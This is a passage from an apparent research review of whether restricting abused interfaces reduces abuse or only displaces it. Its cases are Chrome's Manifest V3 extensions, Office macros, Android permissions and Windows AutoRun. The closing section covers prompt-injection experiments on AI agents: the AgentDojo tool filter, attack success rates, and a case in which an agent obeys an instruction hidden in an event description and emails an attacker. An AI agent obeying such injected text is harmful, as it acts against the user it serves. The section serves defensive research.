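The four blockers were all popular products whose developers had adapted early, so the sample excluded any extension whose developer had given up. *Developers Insight On Manifest v3 Privacy and Security Webextensions* (2025), a qualitative study of developers, is less reassuring about extensions in general. Some developers moved their extensions without losing anything, but others dropped functions or declined to update. Developers on most of the projects raised concerns, including limited benefits for users,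 the loss of crucial interfaces and the need for workarounds.

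## How malicious extensions fared under Manifest V3

The leading ad blockers kept working under Manifest V3 with little measurable loss, and many malicious extensions kept working too. A 2024 laboratory study tested how many known malicious extensions would still work under the new rules. Security companies and browser makers have since described malicious extensions they found in the stores, and these reports show how real attackers responded.

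### Converting 517 malicious extensions

Pantelaios and Kapravelos began with seven years of public reports that identified malicious extensions but did not include their code. They found most of the code they needed in their own archive of 289,000 extensions, which they had built over six years by making a daily copy of every extension that changed in the Chrome Web Store. With help from an outside tracking service, they found malicious versions of 517 extensions, all written for Manifest V2. They spent about 15 minutes on each, reading its code and labelling what it did.

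A program then converted the extensions to Manifest V3. It updated the manifest, replaced the background page with a service worker and swapped outdated commands for their new equivalents. The researchers loaded each converted extension into an automated browser, opened websites where it had permission to run, and compared the browser's network requests with those from a session without the extension. They counted an extension as active if it tried to contact an address on their list of malicious ones.

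After conversion, 154 of the 517 extensions (29.8%) were active. Pantelaios and Kapravelos then adapted the extensions to use files that an extension can offer to web pages, which Manifest V3 still permits. This raised the number active to 290 (56.1%). The increase of 136 equals 37% of the 363 extensions that had failed at first.

| Type of abuse | Extensions with this label | Still active | Share |
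|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting user data | 356 | 123 | 35% |
| Replacing advertisements | 112 | 77 | 69% |
| Modifying the browser | 111 | 88 | 79% |
| Click scams | 33 | 15 | 45% |
| Stealing login details | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Other, such as phishing | 90 | 29 | 32% |

Many extensions have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than the number of extensions. Pantelaios and Kapravelos don't make clear whether the active extensions in this breakdown are the 154 or the 290, but 290 fits the totals better. The active extensions have 334 labels in total. If there were 154 active extensions, they would average 2.2 labels each and the failed extensions barely more than one, which would be an odd split. With 290, the averages are 1.2 and 1.6.

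Every type of abuse survived in some extensions. Data collection, by far the most common, survived in about a third of cases, while most of the extensions that replaced advertisements or modified the browser still worked.

### What the percentages measure

The study's abstract gives a more favourable figure, that Manifest V3 removed 87.8% of the interfaces related to malicious behaviour. In the paper's table, 87.8% is the share of malicious extensions (454 of 517) whose code contained a particular function for running text as code. Manifest V3 restricts that function, but an extension may contain it without needing it for the abuse. Only 63 of the 517 extensions lacked the function, so at least 227 of the 290 that still contacted a listed address under the new rules must have contained it.

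The same table gives reason to doubt that the most disputed change could achieve much. Of the malicious extensions that Pantelaios and Kapravelos studied, only 85 (16.4%) used Web Request at all, and 35 (6.8%) used the blocking form that Google withdrew, so its loss would directly affect few of them. Google's own count, from a different sample, had put the share using Web Request at 42%.

The 29.8% probably overstates how much the new rules themselves stopped. The converter had trouble with extensions that relied heavily on a background page to work with web content, or that needed complex changes to the manifest. Those problems would break an honest extension too, and its developer would then fix it by hand. Pantelaios and Kapravelos did not convert a set of honest extensions for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 363 failures had anything to do with security. They also do not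 report how many of the original extensions would have passed the same test before conversion. A short test would miss malicious extensions that wait for days before acting or stay inactive when they detect signs of being analyzed.

The definition of "active" could also make the number too high. The list of malicious addresses included EasyList and EasyPrivacy, which ad blockers use to recognise ads and trackers. A previously malicious extension could therefore count as active because it contacted an advertising company, even if the conversion had disabled its more harmful functions.

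The first result is best read as an estimate for attackers who convert their extension with a program and do nothing more. Attackers who make money from an extension have good reason to do more, and the second result shows how much one standard repair would help them. Rewriting each extension individually might work better still. The work need not be large, since the converter changed between 20 and 200 lines of code in about 90% of cases. In terms of the earlier cost model, the next route seems to have required little effort from many of these attackers.

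Neither percentage measures abuse in the Chrome Web Store. The researchers loaded the extensions directly into a browser, bypassing the store's review, and counted an extension with ten users the same as one with a million. They tested only Manifest V2 extensions that had already been caught, so the sample excludes attacks designed for the new rules. The test also can't show how many attackers would have given up rather than convert their extensions.

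### What attackers did next

Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 5,551 extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported before (the match with the 154 above is a coincidence). Adding 187 from earlier reports brought the total to 341, of which 29 were AI-themed.

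The researchers conclude that attackers adapted to Manifest V3, but in several of their cases, attackers relied on access that Manifest V3 never removed. One extension offered to help with email and sent the text of messages, including a one-time login code, to an outside server. It could read the messages because users had let it read the page. A legitimate AI email assistant may also have to send a message to a server to draft a reply, so a rule about interfaces can't easily block the malicious extension and allow the legitimate one. Other extensions changed the browser's default search engine, as extensions from real AI search companies do, and collected what people typed.

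A count of malicious extensions is a poor measure of how many people they harmed. The email assistant had 26 users when the researchers examined it, and an imitation of the DeepSeek chatbot had about 350. The count also does not show how many attackers there are, since one scheme that Seetharam and colleagues uncovered involved at least 68 similar extensions and another involved 75.

In June 2026 Microsoft reported a malicious extension that used Declarative Net Request, the interface that replaced the blocking version of Web Request. The extension imitated Perplexity, an AI search service, and used the browser's search setting to send users' searches to its operator's server. Once the searches had reached the operator, Declarative Net Request redirected users to a real search engine, which helped hide the theft because the results looked normal. Microsoft found no definite evidence of stolen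 passwords and did not say how many times the extension had been installed. Google removed it after Microsoft reported it.

A much larger operation had already adapted to the new rules. Microsoft's *Inside StegoAd* (2026) describes 119 malicious extensions with about 2.6 million users, which one operator published through more than 90 disposable developer accounts. They posed as tools such as ad blockers, translators and video downloaders, and did some of what they promised, but became malicious a few days after installation. About 75 earned commissions by redirecting people on their way to shopping and search sites. Microsoft also found that the operator could steal Google passwords and two-factor login codes.

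The operator had been active since at least 2021 and found substitutes for the interfaces that Manifest V3 removed. Declarative Net Request lets an extension change its rules while it runs, which ad blockers use to keep up with new advertisements. The operator used this to switch off protections that websites ask the browser to apply. Microsoft says that whenever the Edge or Chrome store removed a batch of extensions, the operator returned within weeks with altered techniques. It repeatedly changed how it hid its code but kept making money in much the same ways. Microsoft eventually removed all the extensions it had identified from its store and suspended the accounts.

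This is among the clearest cases of displacement in the field evidence, but it comes from one skilled and persistent operator, whom criminologists would expect to continue. A report like Microsoft's would not include attackers who tried Manifest V3, found it too much trouble and stopped.

Operators could also still change an extension's behaviour from outside, despite the ban on remotely hosted code. *260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam* (Underhill, 2026) covers research by the security company LayerX on 30 fake AI assistants with 260,000 users. The interface of these extensions was a web page on the operators' server, so the operators could alter it without sending an update to the Chrome store. Half of the extensions targeted Gmail. After the store removed one extension in February 2025, an identical copy appeared within two weeks.

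Large-scale abuse has continued since Chrome stopped running Manifest V2 extensions. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) describes 18 Chrome extensions and one Edge extension that stole cryptocurrency and login details. They affected 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). In October, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) put the installs of a group of search-redirecting extensions at 13.4 million. Ordinary users had been unable to run Manifest V2 extensions in Chrome since July 2025, so any of these extensions that still worked there in autumn 2026 almost certainly used Manifest V3.

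These figures can't meaningfully be added together, because installs are not the same as current users and different companies often report the same extensions. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* names eight extensions, and at least six of those names also appear on Microsoft's StegoAd list.

Some totals also include extensions that may have leaked data through carelessness rather than theft. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* counts more than 37 million downloads in total. Of these extensions, 287 transmitted browsing histories or search results, but some exposed the data by sending it over unsecured networks, which a developer could do by mistake.

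### Extensions that turned malicious after years of good behaviour

An extension can be harmless when a reviewer approves it and become malicious later. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that five extensions that had worked normally since 2018 became malicious through an update in mid-2024. The update let the group responsible, which researchers call ShadyPanda, run new code in people's browsers and collect their browsing histories.

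The headline figure of 4.3 million overstates how well this method worked. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) attributes only 300,000 of those users to the five long-trusted extensions. The other 4 million had installed Edge extensions from a parallel spyware campaign by the same publisher. Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked* reported that Google and Microsoft have since confirmed that the extensions are gone from their stores.

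Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) attributes the attack to stores checking updates less strictly than new extensions. The group had earned "Featured" or "Verified" badges from the stores before it changed the code. In July 2025, researchers connected at least 18 extensions with more than 2.3 million users to one hijacking campaign. TechSpot's *Chrome and Edge browser extensions secretly hijacked, spied on millions of users* reports that some of these also had badges and many had been available for years.

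The ShadyPanda update made the browser fetch new code every hour, which Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code is supposed to prevent. But Manifest V2 extensions still worked in Chrome in mid-2024, and Malwarebytes doesn't say which version the five extensions used. The case supports the ban if they used Manifest V2, but shows that the ban could fail if they used Manifest V3. Either way, a group could comply with the ban by putting its malicious code in the update itself, and only a reviewer could then stop it.

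Some extensions become malicious after changing hands. Seetharam and colleagues cite The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose developer sold it to someone who then added malicious code. They also mention criminals who tricked developers into giving up their accounts and used them to publish malicious updates. In both cases, the new owner or thief inherits the permissions users have already granted.

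An extension's long record of useful service therefore does little to protect its users. In July 2026 Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a trusted extension with 1.6 million installs, after researchers found that it could harvest data. *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the extension was sending the names of the websites people visited to an outside server.

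### The same extension in two stores

Chrome and Edge are built on the same underlying browser and support almost all the same extension interfaces, so a developer can publish nearly identical extensions for both. Researchers can therefore compare stores run by different companies while the interfaces stay nearly the same. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, February 2026) was the first published study to make this comparison for malicious extensions.

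They started with 6,000 pairs of extensions that an outside tracking service had matched across the Chrome and Edge stores by name, developer and description. They picked out the pairs in which Google had removed the Chrome version for malware, compared the code of the two versions and inspected the closest matches by hand. They confirmed malware in 13 Edge extensions, which had 150,500 users and had stayed in the Edge store for an average of 480 days after Google removed the Chrome versions. Eleven of the 13 were still available when the study period ended in March 2025. Those 11 had almost 134,000 users and had stayed up for an average of 551 days after the Chrome removals.

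One malicious extension, a screen recorder marketed to people who cared about privacy, stole data that keeps users logged in to Facebook. Its developer updated it twice on Edge shortly after Google removed it from Chrome's store.

In December 2025 the researchers reported seven of the extensions that were still available and malicious. Within a day, Microsoft confirmed five as malicious and removed them, so the malware was evidently not hard to recognise once someone pointed it out. Google publishes the reason for some removals, including malware, so routinely checking Google's removals might have led Microsoft to these five much earlier.

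The true number of such extensions is probably higher, because the matching depends on similar names and descriptions, and malicious developers change their details more often than others do. Among malicious Chrome extensions, 20% had changed the developer's name, compared with 11% of all extensions. Chaudhry and colleagues also could not confirm malware in every close match.

The abuse continued on another platform after Google stopped it on one, which fits the definition of displacement. But the developers didn't have to find a new method or even a new store, because their extensions were already on Edge. Removing an interface in both browsers might have stopped some of these extensions, but sharing a list of removed malware would have been simpler and wouldn't have burdened honest developers.

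### What an interface change can fix

A change to an interface applies to every extension, so it can reduce a hijacker's access and require new code to go through the store even when no reviewer suspects the extension.

Sending new code through store review achieves much less if the review misses violations. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, 2024) found serious gaps in Google's reviews. Of the extensions that broke the store's rules, 86% were extremely similar to ones the store had already vetted, and they took months or even years to disappear. Many of these were not strictly malware, and 83% replaced the new-tab page. Still, the store could improve its reviews without removing any interface, by recognising near-copies of extensions it has already examined.

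Other security software offers little help if the Chrome store misses a malicious extension. According to Moreno, antivirus engines detected only 1% of the malicious extensions that the store had flagged.

When an extension is sold or its developer's account is stolen, the response also depends mostly on the store. The store can check who controls the extension, review it again after a transfer and ask users to renew their consent. An interface rule can limit the damage by giving the extension less access, but it provides no way to identify a dishonest new owner.

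Takedowns also need to protect people who have already installed the extension. ThaiCERT warned that users who had installed the 17 extensions before Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed them were still at risk, and advised those users to uninstall the extensions themselves.

Removals aren't always permanent. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that returned to the Chrome store and that Google had at some point removed for malware. Some developers may have fixed a problem or successfully appealed. But in one case, the same version of an extension went in and out of the store several times, and Google labelled it malware only in March 2025, eight months after its final removal.

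### The missing before-and-after figures

The conversion study and the later reports show that abuse can continue under Manifest V3, but not whether the new rules reduced its total amount, or by how much. The study tested old extensions in a laboratory, and the reports describe only what their authors happened to find.

A proper comparison would need the share of users who installed a malicious extension each month, from well before 2021 until well after July 2025. It would also need to record which set of rules each extension followed and when it became malicious, rather than when someone noticed. Otherwise, an extension that turned malicious in 2023 and was discovered in 2026 would look like a failure of Manifest V3. The comparison would also have to adjust for how hard people were looking, because security companies publish more reports when they assign more researchers to extensions,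 even if abuse stays constant.

Public records don't show why most extensions left the Chrome store. Chaudhry and colleagues counted 216,299 that had left. Only 6,382 of them, or 3%, had a malware label, and about 72% had no published reason for leaving. Some in that 72% may have been harmless extensions that their developers withdrew, and Google may have removed others for abuse.

Firefox could have provided a useful comparison because Mozilla kept Manifest V2 and the blocking form of Web Request. If malicious installs had fallen in Chrome after the change but stayed level in Firefox, that would have been good evidence for Google's approach, though the browsers differ in size and in how they review extensions. But neither Mozilla nor Microsoft publishes its reasons for removing extensions.

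Malicious extensions take time to detect, so the most recent period looks cleaner than it was. Google removed the last Manifest V2 extensions from its store in August 2026. If a malicious extension published that month goes undetected for as long as the 11 on Edge did, it will not be found until early 2028.

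## Office macros, Android permissions and AutoRun: what happened after each restriction

Microsoft and Google have restricted other widely abused interfaces, and some of those changes have before-and-after figures, unlike Manifest V3. Microsoft stopped Office from running macros in files from the internet and Windows from automatically starting programs on USB drives. Google limited which Android apps could read text messages, and later which could use an interface designed for people with disabilities.

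### Macros in files from the internet

Many businesses use macros, small programs stored inside Office documents, to automate spreadsheets and forms. Criminals send documents whose macros install malware. The recipient usually had to click a button before the macro would run, so attackers wrote messages that made the document seem important and the click necessary, according to *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, a 2022 analysis by the email security company Proofpoint.

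Microsoft's new default takes that choice away from most users. Files downloaded from the internet often carry a label called the Mark of the Web, and Office on Windows now blocks macros written in VBA, its main macro language, in files with this label. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes several ways for people who depend on legitimate macros to keep using them, such as trusting a particular publisher or folder. Administrators could already turn on a similar block in Office 2016, as Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* explains. The main change in 2022 was that the block was on by default.

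Proofpoint counted the email campaigns that used each type of attachment in October 2021 and June 2022. A container file, such as a disc image or a compressed archive, holds other files. A shortcut is a small Windows file that opens something else.

| Attachment | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | down about 66% |
| Container files and shortcuts together | up nearly 175% |
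| ISO disc images alone | up over 150% |
| Shortcuts alone | up 1,675% |

Attackers could use container files to deliver malicious programs that needed no macro. Documents inside a container also did not always carry the Mark of the Web, so the macro block might not apply to them.

Shortcut campaigns grew almost 18-fold, but from a small base. The combined category less than tripled, so shortcuts can have appeared in at most about 15% of its campaigns at the start.

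These percentages don't show whether the total number of campaigns fell. If there were 100 macro campaigns in October 2021, about 66 disappeared. The 175% increase in the other two types would have offset that loss if they had started with about 38 campaigns between them. The total fell if they started with fewer than that and rose if they started with more. This calculation doesn't account for campaigns that used both macros and containers.

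### Did attackers move before the block?

Proofpoint's count ended before the VBA block took lasting effect. Microsoft announced the block in February 2022 and introduced it in a preview version of Office on April 12. In July it withdrew the block from the standard version because of user feedback, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*, and restarted it on July 27.

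A separate restriction did take effect during the count. From October 2021, Microsoft turned off Excel 4.0 macros, an older type found only in Excel, by default in the newest version. Between December and the following July, it did the same in versions that businesses update less often. This may explain some of the overall fall, but campaigns using VBA macros fell just as steeply. Computer Weekly reported just under 70 VBA campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, a drop of about 70%.

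Attackers may have started to switch because they expected to lose macros. Help Net Security's *Attackers are slowly abandoning malicious macros* dates the start of the decline to Microsoft's announcement. At least ten groups that Proofpoint tracks began using shortcuts from February 2022, and more than half of the 15 groups that used ISO files started after January.

The monthly pattern fits this explanation only partly. VBA campaigns rose slightly in March and April, after the announcement, and several groups contributed. They then fell in May and June, when the block was already in the preview version. Some attackers apparently kept using macros for as long as they worked. One large group can also change the figures by itself. In March, for example, the group behind the Emotet malware caused a spike in Excel 4.0 campaigns. Comparing one October with one June therefore gives only a rough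 estimate of the change.

The number of campaigns is also a poor measure of victims, because a campaign of a million messages counts the same as one of a hundred, and the count doesn't show how many people opened the attachments. The Emotet group sent over 25 million messages in 2022, more than twice as many as the next most prominent group (Proofpoint, 2023). CIS's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* reports that incident cases and malware submissions involving container files rose by 173% from 2021 to 2022 at a centre that supports American state and local governments. This figure is somewhat closer to actual harm and supports the view that attackers switched to containers, though a submitted file may have been caught before it hurt anyone.

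### What replaced macros

About a year after the block, Proofpoint found that criminals who break in through email had stopped using predictable methods and were constantly experimenting. No replacement had proved reliable enough for everyone to adopt. One group would try something new, and others would copy it within weeks or months. Even the Emotet group was slow to adapt.

Attacks evidently took more work after attackers lost macros. They replaced a method that had worked for years with several that each had to be developed and tested. Groups with more time and money could do this more easily, but copying limited the extra work for everyone else.

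Attackers were still changing their methods in 2025. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a group known as TA584 that breaks into organisations and sells the access to other criminals. Its campaigns typically sent tens of thousands of messages to hundreds of organisations. The group changed its methods several times that year, and one of them, ClickFix, tricks users into carrying out the harmful step themselves. Macro attacks had also depended on persuading someone to click, so attackers could still use that skill after macros were restricted.

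Proofpoint followed named groups as they changed methods, which is strong evidence of displacement. But campaign counts don't show how many groups gave up, so nobody can use them to calculate a displacement rate (the share of abusers who continue by another route).

### Android text messages

Many banks and websites send one-time login codes by text message. A malicious Android app that could read those messages could steal the codes, and an attacker who had already stolen the password might need nothing else to log in.

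In October 2018 Google announced that most apps in its Play Store would lose access to text messages and call logs. An app could keep access if its main purpose required it, for instance if the user had chosen it as the default messaging app. Developers had 90 days to remove the permission or submit a form justifying it, and those who submitted one had until March 9, 2019 to comply (Bankhead, 2019, *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*). Google offered narrower interfaces for some common needs, such as verifying accounts by text message.

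By April the number of apps with access had fallen by more than 98%. Samat (2019) reported in *Improving the update process with your feedback* that the vast majority of the affected apps had switched to an alternative or dropped a minor feature. Google repeated the 98% figure the following year. The security company ESET (2020) noted that the remaining 2% needed the data for their core functions.

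This is good evidence that most of the apps had more access than they needed. Removing that access also limits the damage if someone hijacks one of them. But the figure counts apps with a permission, most of which were presumably honest, and doesn't show how many codes criminals stole before or after the change.

The restriction caused problems for honest developers. Samat acknowledged complaints that the form was unclear, that appeals took too long and that it was hard to reach a person at Google. Users also lost some features they valued.

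In June 2019, three months after the deadline, ESET found malicious apps that obtained login codes without reading text messages. The apps imitated a Turkish cryptocurrency exchange and asked for notification access, a permission to read other apps' notifications. A notification for a new text message often contains the code. ESET called the apps the first known malware to get around the new restriction.

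Notification access was a good but imperfect substitute. An app could read only the text that fitted in the notification, though that is usually enough for a short message with a code. It could also read some codes sent by email. The user had to grant the permission, as with access to text messages.

ESET's discovery proves that a substitute existed, but not that many criminals used it. One app had a little over 50 installs when ESET reported it to Google, and another had fewer than 50. But at least two attackers seem to have found the method independently. One of them had an app removed from the store and then uploaded an almost identical one, which ESET reported a day after the first.

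The policy covered only apps in the Play Store, so attackers may also have moved to other sources. Google's built-in malware scanner blocked 1.9 billion malware installs from outside the store in 2019, up from 1.6 billion in each of the two previous years. That increase covers every type of malware and may reflect better detection, so it is very weak evidence that the text-message policy pushed attackers out of the store.

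### Android's accessibility interface

Android's accessibility interface, another permitted channel, gives an app much more than the text of a notification. It lets the app read the screen and press buttons for the user. Blind people need this for screen readers, but criminals have used it to steal passwords and login codes and to make payments without the victim's knowledge, as Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* describes.

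In 2017 Google told developers to justify their use of Android's accessibility interface or risk having their apps removed from the Play Store. From November 2021 it required developers of apps written for Android 12 to submit a declaration and get approval to use the interface. Google still allowed many kinds of app to use it, but developers could label an app an accessibility tool only if it was designed to help people with disabilities.

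In March 2026 Google made that distinction matter more. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reported that a test version of Android blocked all other apps from the interface when the user had turned on Advanced Protection Mode, an optional setting for people who want stronger security. Android also withdraws the permission from those apps if they already have it. The mode blocks apps from unknown sources as well, which makes it harder for malware from outside the Play Store to reach the phone.

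Automation apps, which carry out tasks such as pressing a series of buttons in another app, lose this ability while Advanced Protection Mode is on. ThaiCERT's *Android 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access* (2026) also lists password managers, antivirus software and apps that customise the phone as affected. Android Authority tried an app that displays floating pop-ups and could use it only by turning the mode off altogether. A user who depends on one blocked app may therefore give up the mode's other protections.

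As with other optional restrictions, the people who most need this one may be the least likely to turn it on. Employers could help. Bayton's *Android 17 enterprise features* reports Google's confirmation that they will be able to enforce the mode on work phones. Before-and-after figures would be hard to interpret, because people who choose extra protection probably differ from other users in many ways.

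### AutoRun and the worms on USB drives

The evidence for a large net fall in abuse is much stronger for AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program as soon as someone inserted a disc or drive. Software companies used it to launch installers, and worms (malicious programs that copy themselves between computers) used it to spread on USB drives.

Microsoft limited AutoRun to CDs and DVDs in Windows 7, and in 2009 it offered an optional update that did the same for Windows XP and Vista. On February 8, 2011, it began installing the update automatically. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explained that Microsoft had not acted sooner because AutoRun was a deliberate feature with real benefits, and the company wanted to consult the businesses that relied on it first. Customers who preferred the old behaviour could restore it.

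Microsoft measured the result with its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which scans more than 600 million computers each month for common malware. The table shows how infections by worms that used AutoRun changed between January and May 2011. The first three figures come from Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) and the last two rows from Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade*.

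| Version of Windows | Automatic update in February 2011 | Change in infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vista Service Pack 2 | Yes | down 82% |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | Yes | down 68% |
| XP Service Pack 3 | Yes | down 62% |
| XP Service Pack 2 | No, Microsoft no longer supported it | little change |
| Windows 7 | No, it already had the restriction | little change |

The older version of XP is the most useful comparison because those computers were still exposed. If worms had been dying out for some other reason, infections should have fallen there too. Windows 7 is a weaker comparison because it had fewer infections to begin with. People still using an unsupported version of XP may have been less careful than others, but that alone would hardly explain why infections fell sharply on the versions that received the update, just after it arrived.

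Other figures from the time exaggerate the effect or are harder to interpret. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reported just over 400,000 infections in May 2011, down from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010. But that peak came eight months before the automatic update, so some of the decline may have preceded the update. Comparing January with May avoids most of this problem.

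Infection attempts also declined on computers that were already well protected, which Microsoft attributed to fewer infected machines spreading the worms. Criminologists would call this diffusion of benefits. It is a little surprising that the unsupported XP computers did not benefit in the same way, perhaps because they went on infecting one another.

### Did the worms find another way in?

Microsoft's count covers whole families of worms, including infections that did not involve AutoRun, so it is a much better test of whether abuse fell or moved than a count of attacks through AutoRun alone. Conficker, one of the best-known worms of the time, could also spread by guessing passwords and through an old flaw in Windows. If those methods had made up for the infections lost through AutoRun, the total number of Conficker infections would not have fallen.

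*Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 11* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) shows that the infection rate for all the malware that the removal tool looks for also fell on XP Service Pack 3 and Vista after the update. Infections with Rimecud, a worm that relied heavily on AutoRun, fell by an average of 2.1 computers per 1,000 scanned on the updated versions of Windows and by only 0.1 on Windows 7.

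Some abuse continued by other means. In 2010, several malware families that had used AutoRun began exploiting a flaw in the way Windows displayed shortcuts. Attacks using that flaw increased greatly in the second quarter of 2011, but the shift had begun before the automatic update, so the update can't have caused all of it. Microsoft had also fixed the shortcut flaw in August 2010, so a computer that installed updates automatically would normally have been protected against both kinds of attack.

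A few other worms and viruses became more common on XP and Vista in the same period, but not enough to cancel out the fall. Adware, which shows unwanted ads, became the category that Microsoft's desktop security products detected most often. Part of that rise came from programs Microsoft had only just begun to count, and Faulhaber and colleagues do not link it to the loss of AutoRun.

However, detections of Autorun, Microsoft's general label for worms that used the feature, fell by only about 1% in the company's desktop security products between the first and second quarters of 2011. Those products also report malware they block before it infects anything, whereas the removal tool counts actual infections. The difference suggests that many infected drives were still in circulation but fewer could infect a computer.

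The improvement seems to have lasted, at least in businesses. McRee (2013), in *Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report (SIRv14) released*, wrote that AutoRun threats and Conficker each fell by a further 37% as a share of threats on business computers between 2011 and late 2012, while attacks through websites became more prominent. The number of these threats may not have fallen with their share, and Poremba (2012), in *Old malware problem resurfaces*, described a return of AutoRun malware. Some of the rise in web attacks may have come from criminals who switched because they no longer found worms profitable. Web attacks would also have grown somewhat without the update, because people were doing more online.

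### Comparing the restrictions

The outcomes differ partly because attackers had better substitutes in some cases than in others. The table also compares how hard it was to switch, whether the new rule applied by default, and whether the platform owner closed the substitute.

| | AutoRun on USB drives | Office macros | Android text messages | Android accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest substitute | A flaw that Microsoft had already fixed | Other email attachments | Notifications showing the same codes | Not yet clear |
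| Cost of switching | High on updated computers | Moderate, with repeated changes of method | Low | Not yet clear |
| Who got the restriction | All supported XP and Vista computers, by default | Office users on Windows, by default | All apps in the Play Store | Only users who turn it on |
| Substitute closed? | Yes, before the automatic update | Not by the macro block | Individual apps removed | Not yet clear |
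| Evidence on abuse | Large net fall | Clear displacement, total unknown | A few displaced apps, total unknown | None yet |

Email attackers who lost Office macros still had their mailing lists, stolen accounts and skill at writing persuasive messages, so they needed only a different attachment. Attackers who stole login codes on Android needed a different permission. The AutoRun restriction set USB worms back more, because AutoRun had let them run without the attacker having to persuade anyone. Worms could still use AutoRun on CDs and DVDs, but Shostack expected this to be of little use to attackers because people burn discs much less often than they plug in USB drives.

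AutoRun also provides the best evidence on defaults. The optional update had been available since 2009, but infections peaked in June 2010 and fell sharply only after Microsoft began installing the update for everyone. Attackers were also still sending malicious macros years after Office 2016 let administrators block them. Both cases support Google's argument for changing Chrome's rules for all ordinary extensions and cast doubt on how much an optional mode in Android can reduce total abuse.

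The AutoRun restriction did well on every point, so these cases can't show which one mattered most. It also had an advantage that the table leaves out. A worm spreads from each infected computer to others, so a restriction that blocks only some infections can still make the worm die out. Suppose that each infected computer passes a worm to 1.2 others before someone cleans it. Starting from 100 infections, the tenth round produces about 620 new ones. If an update halves the rate to 0.6, the tenth round produces fewer than one. Email attackers don't depend on earlier victims, so they can send just as many messages after a failed campaign as after a successful one.

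## Experiments on giving AI agents fewer tools

Researchers can run the same attack on the same AI agent with and without a restriction and compare the results, whereas Microsoft and Google could only observe what attackers did after the companies restricted an interface. Most of the restrictions researchers test are milder than removing a tool permanently, because an agent that loses a tool for one task can get it back for the next.

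### How a tool call works

A model can't run a tool itself. The developer's software first sends the model a description of each tool, with its name, its purpose and the details it needs. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for experiments on prompt injection, these descriptions go into the model's prompt. To use a tool, the model writes a request that names it and fills in the details, such as the recipient and text of an email. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then decides what to do next. Prompt injection usually enters through these results, because they may include a web page or an email that a stranger wrote.

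A developer can therefore restrict a tool in two places, the tool descriptions given to the model and the software that runs the tools. Leaving out a tool's description makes the model unlikely to request it, but the model can still do so, for example if the tool's name appears in text it reads. The limit is firm only if the software refuses every request for a tool that is not on the current allowlist. Iyer and Babu state that their own defence depends on this condition.

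Deciding which tools belong on a list is much harder than checking a request against it, which takes almost no time. In the system described in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), ordinary code checks each call in about six millionths of a second.

### AgentDojo's tool filter

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In each case, the agent may come across an injected instruction while doing the user's task.

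One of the defences tested was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model looks at the user's request and picks the tools it will need.

The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without a defence, the same type of attack succeeded in 48% of cases in one of the paper's experiments and 58% in another. The filter worked well because many user tasks required only reading, while the attacks required an action such as sending an email.

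In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that pays a bill must be able to send money, and an attacker may want it to send money too. If attacks succeeded at the usual rate in these cases and never in the others, the overall success rate would be between 8% and 10%. Debenedetti and colleagues observed a similar rate, 7.5%, so the filter probably did little where the task and the attack needed the same tools.

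They also expected the filter to fail when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when a user gives it several tasks in one conversation. Some attacks need no extra tool, such as a hotel listing written to make the agent recommend that hotel.

The filter still does well on the same benchmark. Shavit scored it again on 76 of the tasks and found an attack success rate of 6.5%, with no loss of task completion.

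Shavit's own defence goes further by having a model write a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The plan lists the tools the agent may use and any details the request specifies, such as a named recipient. Code then checks every tool call against the plan. In one case, a user asked for the email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event. The event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker, and the agent, running without the defence, sent the email. Shavit's check would have blocked it because the plan included only calendar and contact look-ups.

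The full version cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. The allowlist provided most of the protection, while rules about the order of calls caused the most false alarms. Shavit then dropped the ordering rules and stopped checking tools that only look up the user's own data. After these changes, attack success was 4.3%, and the check flagged a call in 27.6% of harmless tasks and blocked one in 8.8%. The check still covered the tool for opening web pages because a web address can carry data out, the same risk that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode addresses.

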